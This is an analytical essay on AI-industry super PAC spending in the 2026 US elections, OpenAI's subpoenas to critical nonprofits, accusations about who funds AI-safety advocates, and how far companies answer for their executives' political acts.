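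A true advertisement from a committee with an uninformative name is better described as evasive than deceptive, because viewers get accurate information about the candidate but have to guess who the sponsor is. Think Big's attack on Bores is worse because it combined an unsupported claim with a show of outrage about Palantir that one of the network's donors had good reason not to share. A committee could avoid most of the problem by adding a line such as "funded by AI investors" to its disclaimer, but neither network has an incentive to do so while voters distrust the industry.

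### What happened in November

AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by election day, $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, according to technology writer Molly White's tracker of industry money (White, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, 2026). These figures include primaries and combine spending by the two camps. The contest over Bores accounts for about a third of the total.

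After that primary the networks became much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White's guide gives a figure of 72% for competitive races, but that figure includes close primaries and the crypto industry's much larger spending. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites.

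The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where it backed Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. White reports nearly $4.1 million in AI money supporting Graham, including in her primary runoff, while Stan reports $4.8 million from two committees linked to the network. Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the election.

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the source for all the results below except Stan's higher figure for South Carolina. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside both networks.

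| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future, for Graham (R) | Andrews (D) |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 from Larsen's committee for Manny Rutinel (D) in the primary | Rutinel |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance against her later | Don Davis (D) |
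| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future for Mike Rogers (R) | Abdul El-Sayed (D) |

Stan reports that Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First's own record was mixed, as the Alabama race shows, and most Republicans either camp supported in close races lost. Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that year, so even a committee that backed them at random would have seemed to choose well.

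AI was part of the reason for the Democratic wins, though. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape key races, and voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Some candidates attacked their opponents for having the industry's support. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found advertisements about "tech accountability" in 136 federal and gubernatorial races, including one that attacked Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's backing. That category is broad and includes complaints about Elon Musk and electricity bills. The group also wants Democrats to believe this message wins, and it finished its count before anyone had voted. Still, the count shows that many campaigns thought an association with the industry would hurt their opponents.

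### What results can show about influence

Win rates are a nearly useless measure of influence. A committee that spends $10,000 on each of 19 candidates who are certain to win and $10 million on one who loses can claim that 95% of its candidates won, although more than 98% of its money went to supporting the loser. In 2026, crypto and AI committees together spent on 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt. These contests made up 61% of their races but received only 18% of their money. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White explains such spending as a way to reward loyalty and improve the win rate.

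A loss doesn't prove that the spending failed, either. Graham might have lost by more without the advertisements, and there is no way to test this. More importantly, a network that wants to influence legislators should be judged by what legislators do, which election results don't measure. If a state senator quietly drops an AI bill because she fears being targeted as Bores was, her decision won't appear in any filing.

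The direct evidence of such fear is thin. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on the forum LessWrong, which cites unnamed contacts in Washington who said that advisers were warning members of Congress against pro-safety positions. The claim is third-hand, and it comes from people who want the public to worry about the network.

There is better evidence of legislators who were not afraid. In Utah, Doug Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs and won a State Senate seat after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests that its threat to punish supporters of regulation had become fairly selective. But these cases include only people who spoke up and leave out those who kept quiet, who are the people the theory is about.

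Researchers could test the theory more directly by checking whether legislators in competitive primaries stopped sponsoring AI bills after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, while colleagues in safe seats continued. The results would still need careful interpretation, because the politics of AI changed so much over the same months.

### The case for the spending

The best defense of super PAC spending applies equally to both networks:

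1. Persuading voters is political speech, and reaching them costs money.
2. Spending that no candidate controls does not buy favors from candidates.
3. Advertisements give voters information they would otherwise lack.
4. Voters make the decision and can reject the message.
5. So the spending is legitimate, however large it is.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An opponent or supporter of a bill who could speak but not pay for airtime would reach very few people.

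The second argument is the reasoning of *Citizens United*, and it is less secure. A network that announces what it rewards does not need a private deal. Members of Congress can earn its support with a public vote, and they know roughly what the support is worth. Defenders can correctly answer that unions and environmental groups have long published lists of friends and enemies. AI networks are not unusual in size either. By late May, a super PAC affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had spent $11.6 million, compared with Think Big's $8.2 million, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). But these comparisons show only that the practice is familiar, not that the spending has no influence on how members vote.

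These advertisements do worst on the third premise. Voters in Oregon learned that Val Hoyle stands up to drug companies, but not what the AI industry wanted from her. The "patchwork" advertisement in New York is an exception and shows that a super PAC can argue about AI if it wants to. Bores told The Intercept that the attacks on him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He was right, but that happened because reporters explained who was paying for them.

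Events in 2026 strongly supported the fourth premise. Voters elected Lasher without help from either AI network and chose Andrews despite millions of dollars of opposing advertising. These results are evidence against the fear that AI companies can simply buy elections.

### The case against

Critics who accept all that can still object that the money works on legislators before any voter is involved:

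1. Legislators want to keep their seats.
2. A network can credibly threaten to spend millions against a member over an AI bill.
3. Few voters would otherwise decide on that issue.
4. So members give the network's wishes more weight than the bill's merits or their constituents' views justify.
5. This can happen even if the network loses most of the races it enters.

The threat of attack ads can deter a lawmaker even if the network would probably fail to unseat her. Suppose a congresswoman has a 90% chance of reelection and thinks an advertising campaign against her would reduce it to 80%. By her estimate, the campaign would double her risk of losing her job, from 10% to 20%, and she may decide that one AI bill is not worth that risk. Bores similarly warned that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers.

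The threat has to stay credible, and it is weaker than it was. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million, and a member of Congress who watched its spending in New York and South Carolina may now think that an attack would bring donations and sympathetic press. White argues that crypto committees have lost leverage for the same reason. State legislators may be more worried, since a legislator in an obscure race could not expect the $19 million of help that Bores had.

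On the third premise, Rogelberg cites a survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen faster than any other. If it keeps rising, ordinary voters will punish or reward members for their AI votes, and a network's threats will matter less.

The critics have not established the fourth premise. To show that a network distorted a member's judgment, they would need to know how she would have voted without it. Perhaps she would have listened too much to another lobby, or perhaps the industry's complaint about fifty different state laws persuaded her. The critics must also apply the argument to Public First. Its promise to protect friendly legislators gives legislators a reason to support safety bills that is unrelated to the bills' merits. Counter-spending may make members less afraid of one donor, but only by making them more dependent on another.

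A narrower objection doesn't depend on guessing a member's motives. The usual justification for threatening to oppose politicians over their votes is that voters will judge those votes. In New York the voters mostly heard about ICE, while other legislators understood that the attack was about the RAISE Act. The network could therefore punish Bores for his AI bill without persuading voters in the 12th District that anything was wrong with it.

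## Subpoenas, accusations and other pressure on opponents

An advocacy group has no seat to lose, so a super PAC can't punish it as Leading the Future tried to punish Bores. But opponents may be able to exploit the group's tiny budget, expose its confidential sources or damage its reputation. The Acutus site, for example, asked an activist's business clients whether they would keep working with him.

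Intimidation discourages people from speaking by frightening them or making them suffer for it, whatever the merits of what they have to say. Harsh criticism, by contrast, only makes a speaker less likely to be believed, and the speaker can answer it. Litigation is harder to judge because even a justified lawsuit costs other people money and makes them lose sleep.

Suppose a restaurant owner sues a rival for paying people to post bad reviews. Her lawyers send a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, to a local food blogger. They can reasonably ask whether the rival paid him, but not for all his messages to the city council about a new kitchen hygiene rule. Those messages would help her fight the rule, not win the case.

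Outsiders can look for signs that the owner is trying to intimidate the blogger. Her demand looks worse if it is much broader than her case requires, if it arrives while the council is debating the rule, or if the blogger can't afford a lawyer. It looks worse still if he then stops writing about hygiene. None of these signs proves a bad motive, because lawyers often ask for too much and the timing may be a coincidence.

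### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, which wanted to restructure its for-profit business. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, had sued to stop it. In its counterclaims that April, OpenAI (2025) accused him of a campaign of harassment that included a "fake takeover bid". A federal judge ruled in August that Musk had to face those claims, according to Malay Mail (2025). Proof that Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the restructuring would have helped OpenAI's case.

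At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received one in early August. Encode had supported some of Musk's arguments in an amicus brief, a filing by a non-party to the case. It was also working for SB 53, which the legislature had not yet passed.

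OpenAI later published its nine requests to Encode, which thezvi reproduces. The table groups them by subject.

| What OpenAI requested | Relevance to the Musk lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Musk's role in founding Encode, and any money from him | Direct |
| Contacts with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit | Direct for Musk, weaker for the others |
| Musk's role in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
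| Documents about bids to buy OpenAI | Direct, if Encode had any |
| The name of every funder, with amounts and dates | Weak, since OpenAI could have asked only about Musk and his companies |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance and structure | Weak |
| All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI | None, except for any involvement by Musk |

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that other groups received similar demands. One was the Midas Project, whose only employee, Tyler Johnston, says it took in less than $75,000 the year before. OpenAI demanded the names of all its funders and all its documents about OpenAI's structure, which would have included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. It asked another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, for its documents on SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year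 earlier, and on a bill that might have blocked the restructuring. OpenAI also subpoenaed the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had already told the company it had no relationship with Musk.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena to Encode a routine step. He wrote that Encode had taken Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said lawyers normally start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He also said that sheriff's deputies often serve papers part-time, and that the one who served Calvin at home during dinner had called ahead.

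The use of a deputy to serve the subpoena is the weakest part of the case against OpenAI. Somebody has to deliver a subpoena, and Calvin remembers giving the deputy a fist bump. Kwon is also right that opening demands tend to be broad, but negotiating them costs money. Encode had three full-time employees and found a lawyer who worked for free, which Calvin says saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The SB 53 request is also hard to explain as a broad first attempt to ask about Musk, because OpenAI asked about his involvement separately.

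The best legal criticism came from Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and then campaigned against its restructuring. In posts that thezvi quotes, Page accepted that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment if the requests were narrow and had some basis. But filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to a lawsuit, and at least three of the nonprofits had not filed one. They shared a record of criticizing the restructuring, and Page noted that they had all publicly criticized Musk too.

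The timing of the subpoenas is only limited evidence that OpenAI meant to pressure its opponents. OpenAI served Calvin in the same month that it asked Newsom to let companies like itself satisfy state rules in other ways. Johnston's subpoena arrived on August 19, before the attorneys general of California and Delaware had decided whether to allow the restructuring. But OpenAI had filed its counterclaims in April, so its lawyers would probably have been collecting evidence that summer anyway. The request about SB 1047 could not have influenced any vote on the bill, which had already failed.

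Perhaps nobody planned to frighten the nonprofits. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired very aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them, though he didn't think that was much better. He said he had covered such cases for 20 years and had never heard of a company behaving like this. Kwon defended the requests rather than blaming the lawyers and apologizing.

Some of OpenAI's own staff disagreed with him. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He thought Musk really was trying to harm the company, but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) also quotes Helen Toner, a former board member, who objected to "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in OpenAI's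 policy work.

Field reports that in August a judge who had allowed questions about Musk's takeover bid began to reconsider after seeing how much evidence OpenAI was demanding. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that on August 29 a magistrate judge postponed further evidence-gathering about the bid and any role Meta had played in it. The ruling weakened the basis for some of the requests to Encode, but it did not decide whether a nonprofit had to hand over its donors' names or its emails about SB 53.

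Encode refused to produce any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Under federal rules, the recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, and the sender must then ask a judge to enforce it. Kwon wrote in October that the time for collecting evidence was over.

The subpoenas still did some damage. Johnston says that every insurer he approached afterwards refused him legal coverage, at least one because of the dispute. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

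However, the critics were still speaking out in May 2026, when a coalition of more than 50 organizations was pressing California's attorney general to revisit the deal that had allowed the restructuring, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But if a former employee decided not to talk to the Midas Project for fear that OpenAI would obtain the messages, there would be no record of that decision.

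Musk lost his case that month. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. OpenAI had started with a reasonable question about him and added demands it could not justify. It is well documented that those demands were broad and that resources were unequal, but not that OpenAI intended to silence anyone.

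### What the law protects

A SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation, is a weak claim filed mainly to make a critic pay for a defense. Most states have laws against them. In California, someone sued for speaking on a public issue can ask the court to strike the claim early. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning or pay the defendant's legal fees. In 2024 a federal judge applied this law to a lawsuit by Musk's social network, X, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research critical of X. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

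California's anti-SLAPP law would not have helped Encode, because OpenAI had not sued it and so there was no claim to strike. The EU's 2024 anti-SLAPP directive has the same limitation. It lets courts dismiss unfounded claims but is not aimed at demands for documents.

Encode had a better defense in associational privilege, which lets a group withhold internal papers if handing them over would discourage people from joining or working with it. The privilege grew out of the Supreme Court's decision protecting the NAACP's membership list. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court for California and other western states applied it to internal messages of the campaign for a ballot measure against same-sex marriage. Once a group shows that disclosure could plausibly discourage participation, its opponent must show that the material is highly relevant, the request is carefully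 limited, and the information is unavailable elsewhere.

The demands for every funder and for everything on SB 53 would probably have failed that test. thezvi, who calls his analysis amateur and used OpenAI's chatbot to help with it, reached the same view. OpenAI had a much better claim to records of gifts from Musk, though it could also have requested those from him. The privilege mainly protects messages inside a campaign, so Encode's emails to legislators were less protected than its strategy memos.

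### Claims that Musk or China pays the critics

Ann O'Leary, then a lawyer for OpenAI, said that the nonprofits "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" about their funding, and that their backers might own stakes in OpenAI's competitors. One of the odder pieces of evidence, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, was that the chair of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, which opposed the restructuring, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after the street's former name and that Musk knew nothing about it.

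OpenAI had a somewhat better argument about Encode. According to MEXC, a crypto exchange that republishes news, Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. But the link is indirect, and Calvin says Musk does not fund Encode and has never spoken to it. The Midas Project also denied the accusation, and said it had called Musk's management of xAI so bad that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison", as quoted in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

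Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) reports that OpenAI first became suspicious of the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity because the group's arguments resembled Musk's. This resemblance is poor evidence that Musk secretly funded the group, since many people who worry about AI safety opposed OpenAI's restructuring for their own reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI complained to California's political ethics regulator that the coalition might have invented its leaders' identities and failed to report lobbying, according to ChainCatcher, a crypto news site. The coalition denied any link to Musk.

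If OpenAI was right about the invented identities, the coalition had seriously deceived people, and a regulator was the proper place to take the complaint. A regulator can examine a group's finances without disclosing them to its opponent. In April 2026 Kwon also asked two attorneys general to investigate Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). That request at least accused Musk himself rather than organizations he might have funded.

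Legislators benefit from knowing who funds a campaign, and Encode could address much of the suspicion by naming its large donors. But OpenAI's own conduct made it an awkward advocate for transparency. In January 2026, O'Leary signed the state filing for the child safety coalition whose later emails did not mention OpenAI.

There was less evidence for the claims about China, according to NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said some local opposition to data centers was "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and an investor in a huge data center planned for Utah, said his team had studied IP addresses and found two "cells" in the state working for the Chinese government. He identified the cells as the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consultancy Elevate Strategies, and named current and former employees.

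Both groups denied it. Kevin O'Leary had alleged that millions of dollars were coming from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR found that the nonprofit's 2024 revenue was about $200,000, similar to previous years. He did not answer NPR's questions. The nonprofit mocked him in a fundraising video featuring a hammer and sickle, so he evidently failed to silence it. Still, publicly calling private employees foreign agents is worse than insulting a whole movement, because it can expose those employees to harassment.

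The Chinese network that OpenAI exposed in June was real, but Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's threat investigations, said it showed no signs of succeeding and had joined a debate that "existed already." Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, had found little Chinese activity on the subject, though he couldn't rule out secret payments. In a Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed data centers in their communities, so China would hardly need to create opposition.

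### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and crypto, blamed consumers' negative views of AI on what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase suggests a coordinated, well-funded campaign, and it has some basis. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take the risk of human extinction seriously. The money helped people find jobs in AI companies, think tanks and the federal government. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic.

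Sacks's claim that donors manufactured the public's dislike of AI is much weaker. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among possible concerns about AI, below jobs and human relationships. The foundation had no reason to invent a result so discouraging to its own side. If the donors had shaped public opinion, people would probably worry more about extinction, the danger the donors paid to publicize.

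Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes its safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw "a real risk" that many people in the movement were "too cozy" with those companies. That worry is more specific than Sacks's slogan and easier to check.

### The attack on Altman's home

Lehane and others in the industry blamed "doomers" for the 2026 Molotov attack on Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. This suggests that he cared about the subject, but not that the book or any safety group told him to attack anyone.

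Some activists have given the industry better grounds for complaint. John Sherman's podcast remark about people burning down data centers was a prediction, but listeners could easily hear approval in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the book's co-author, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that broke an international ban. He was proposing that states enforce a treaty, and he has rejected attacks by individuals, but it was foreseeable that some readers would miss the distinction.

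Staff at AI companies have also faced direct threats. In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after a reported threat from a former member of Stop AI, a group that blockades the company's offices. Stop AI said it had expelled the man after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and had warned the police that AI developers might be in danger. A blockade inconveniences employees, who can walk away from it, but a threat to hurt them is intimidation whatever its timing or breadth. Stop AI acted responsibly by alerting the police, though a group that asks people to take drastic action should expect to attract some who will go too far.

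The charge against the wider movement can be set out as an argument:

1. Safety advocates say that AI companies may cause human extinction.
2. Someone who believes this may conclude that violence against the companies is justified.
3. The alleged attacker appears to have believed it.
4. Therefore the advocates share responsibility for the attack.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. If warning of extinction were enough to make someone responsible, Altman would share the blame, because in 2023 he signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

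Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if they intend to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A book about superintelligent AI does not come close to meeting that standard. The standard protects so much speech because officials could otherwise use one person's crime to silence everyone who shared his opinions.

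Moral responsibility can begin earlier. For example, an engineer with good evidence that a dam will probably collapse and drown the town below has to say so, even though a frightened resident might attack the dam's owner. She would share some of the blame for an attack if she had exaggerated the danger to raise money, published the owner's address, or told residents that no lawful remedy could save them. She would share more if she had learned that a particular resident was planning an attack and kept talking to him in the same way.

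AI safety advocates can describe a catastrophe as vividly as their evidence supports, but they should be honest about how uncertain it is and say plainly that violence is wrong. Vague hints are worse than a frank warning, because the speaker can deny them later while an angry listener takes them seriously. Accusations like Lehane's need similar care. He could have named a statement that encouraged violence and criticized whoever made it. Instead, he blamed "doomers" in general, which linked thousands of people who had only argued for regulation to an alleged crime.

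## Whether companies answer for their executives and match their public positions

OpenAI could itself complain of guilt by association when critics call Leading the Future its super PAC. The company says it has never given the network any money. But its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped set up the network. Critics can therefore fairly ask when an executive's political acts are also the company's.

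### Four ways to decide whose act it is

The simplest test of whether a company answers for political spending is whose money paid for it, but this works badly for company PACs, the committees that many corporations run to support candidates. By law, a company PAC's money comes from voluntary gifts by people such as executives and shareholders, and the PAC may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. People generally treat the PAC's donations as the company's because the company runs the committee.

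Company PACs suggest that a company's responsibility for a political group depends more on directing it than on funding it. If a company's lobbyists choose a group's leaders or approve its advertisements, the company is responsible for those decisions, whoever pays. But outsiders can rarely tell who directs a group.

Asking who benefits is much less reliable. Leading the Future's campaign for preemption would have helped Meta, even though Meta belongs to neither network. The fact that a company benefits therefore justifies little more than investigating it.

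Another question is whether the company objected. California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so OpenAI probably could not have forbidden Brockman's gift. It could still have said that it disagreed with how the network spent the money.

Courts face a similar problem when someone signs a contract for a company without permission. The contract binds the company if its own conduct led the other party to believe the signer had authority, or if the company later learned of the deal and accepted the benefits. The signer's own claim to have authority is not enough. This is only an analogy, but it helps with a common complaint about OpenAI. Dave Kasten, a policy strategist quoted in Obsolete, says congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Their belief counts against OpenAI only if OpenAI did something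 to encourage it.

### Brockman's gifts

Brockman says he gave in a personal capacity, but according to Obsolete, he told WIRED in February 2026 that his political donations served OpenAI's mission. Those donations included another $25 million to a super PAC supporting President Trump.

The remark makes it hard to treat the gifts as a private matter, like a donation to a hospital, but it doesn't prove that Brockman was acting for OpenAI. A person can believe in an employer's mission and spend their own money on it. Fortune (2025) also introduced the network as backed by "OpenAI President Greg Brockman", and legislators reading that title would naturally have thought of the company.

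The New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer argues that personal giving by executives lets a company "have it both ways", disowning the donations or claiming them as convenient. The temptation is real, but he gives no example of OpenAI claiming credit for Brockman's donations.

Brockman's money did not give him control of the network either. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the network, put the couple's $25 million at about a third of the $75 million the network had raised at the time. Their share was a fifth of the $125 million it eventually raised. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave at least twice as much as the couple.

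Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, did describe OpenAI itself as a funder. In May 2026 he texted a reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt with the network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. OpenAI denied giving money to either organization, and a spokesman for Leading the Future said that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions.

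Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. Leamer said his money came through Leading the Future, and a gift from OpenAI by that route should have appeared in a federal filing. His claim that the funders "have a say" is harder to dismiss, because he was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent it. But he didn't say what OpenAI had asked for, or whether it got it.

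### Lehane's part in founding the group

Lehane's role is a bigger problem for OpenAI than Brockman's money, because influencing AI policy is Lehane's job. The Wall Street Journal reported that he, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policy. WIRED later wrote that he "helped set up" the network. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles think he picked Vlasto to co-lead it, and that neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked.

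The two men had worked together before. According to Nathan Calvin of Encode, Vlasto was the main spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Lehane had helped create. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that Lehane could shut down Leading the Future in its current form. Page invited corrections, and Obsolete notes that nobody offered any. That silence on social media is weak evidence, particularly because lawyers may have told the people involved not to reply.

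Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way", was "not involved" in the network's decisions and had given it no feedback since its launch. He told another outlet that OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics". Asked about the network, he said, "That's not OpenAI". The Tech Oversight Project quotes that remark to reject it.

Nothing published contradicts his claim that he stepped back. The network's behavior is ambiguous too. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, after OpenAI did so in spring 2026. Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act while spending millions to defeat its sponsor, Alex Bores. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, had opposed both measures, so the network seemed to be moving away from the firm's position and towards OpenAI's. But Build American AI waited until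 the Illinois bill had passed, when it gave up nothing by endorsing it, and public opinion was pushing everyone in the same direction.

The evidence supports holding OpenAI partly responsible for the network's existence, because its chief lobbyist helped design a body that would lobby on his employer's main concern. There isn't enough evidence to hold the company responsible for particular advertisements, such as the ones about Bores and ICE.

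### The staff backlash

OpenAI's employees put more pressure on the company than any regulator did. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), which draws on internal Slack messages.

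OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also asks advocacy groups to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid astroturfing.

Some employees were pleased with the post. The researcher Shantanu Jain wrote that staff could now show it to congressional aides, and he took the passage on astroturfing as criticism of Leading the Future. But OpenAI didn't accuse the group of anything or mention that Lehane had helped found it, although it said that employees were free to advise political organizations in a personal capacity.

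Days later, Transformer reports, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind several of the anonymous X accounts that Taylor Lorenz and the Midas Project had exposed. The admission ties the accounts to one of the network's contractors but doesn't show that the network's leaders ordered them. OpenAI had just condemned this kind of conduct in general terms.

About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company. He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give $50 million in total, and in February it had told The New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the public learned of the change only when the Times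 published the message on September 30.

The delay mattered because, for more than three months, a legislator who feared being targeted as Bores was could have believed that another $25 million was coming. The network's filings would have shown that the money was late, but not that Brockman had changed his mind. He had no legal duty to announce the change. Still, the couple had let the network advertise the pledge, and telling only OpenAI's staff left everyone else with the wrong figure for the network's funding.

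Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 in July to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's reversal. His message mentioned the distraction for "people here", which supports the claim of inside pressure. Ron Conway, who donated to the same network as Brockman, also came to regret his gift, according to his aide Jay Carney.

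In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that AI companies' spending on the midterms was clearly not working. He doubted that money would improve public opinion of AI and thought the industry should address people's concerns. ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, reports that he also tried to distance OpenAI from the investors paying to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future.

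*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presents Altman's remark as a confession of failure, but he was describing the industry's spending, and OpenAI denies that any of it was its own. More importantly, he was complaining about results, so his objection would not have applied if the advertisements had made AI popular. Lehane came closer to saying that the network had done something wrong when he commented on tactics, but he didn't say which ones.

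### The same tests applied to Anthropic

Anthropic's case is simpler in one respect, because the company gave its own money to Public First Action, the pro-regulation nonprofit, and announced it. It can't disown the group as OpenAI disowns Leading the Future, and it hasn't tried to. Anthropic's first gift was $20 million in February 2026. *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, a CNN report by Gold, quotes the company as saying that it didn't "want to sit on the sideline" while governments wrote the rules. By the autumn its gifts had reached $40 million.

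| Act | Whose money | Who made the decision | The company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future | Their own | The Brockmans | Disowned the network in June 2026 |
| Lehane's advice on founding it | None | OpenAI's head of global affairs | Confirmed that he was consulted |
| $40 million to Public First Action | Anthropic's | Anthropic | Announced it |
| Dario Amodei's $1 million to Public First's super PAC | His own | Anthropic's chief executive | None reported |
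| $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance | Seven OpenAI employees' | The employees | Says staff may give as they like |

Anthropic said its money could not go to elections, but money is interchangeable, so a donation with that condition can still increase election spending. Suppose a nonprofit raises $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $18 million of it on elections and $12 million on research and advertisements about bills. A company then gives it $40 million that it may not spend on elections. The nonprofit can use the new money to pay for the research and advertisements and move the original $12 million to elections, which raises its election budget from $18 million to $30 million without breaking its promise.

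But the nonprofit can't spend more than $30 million on elections, which is all that the other donors gave. Without the condition, it could have spent the whole $70 million. The condition sets a low limit only if the group has few other donors.

Outsiders can't check where Public First Action got the money it passed to its super PACs. Public First could clear this up by naming its large donors, or by publishing an audited statement that it kept Anthropic's money in a separate account. The source matters in practice because, as Hashim and Irwin report, Public First gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

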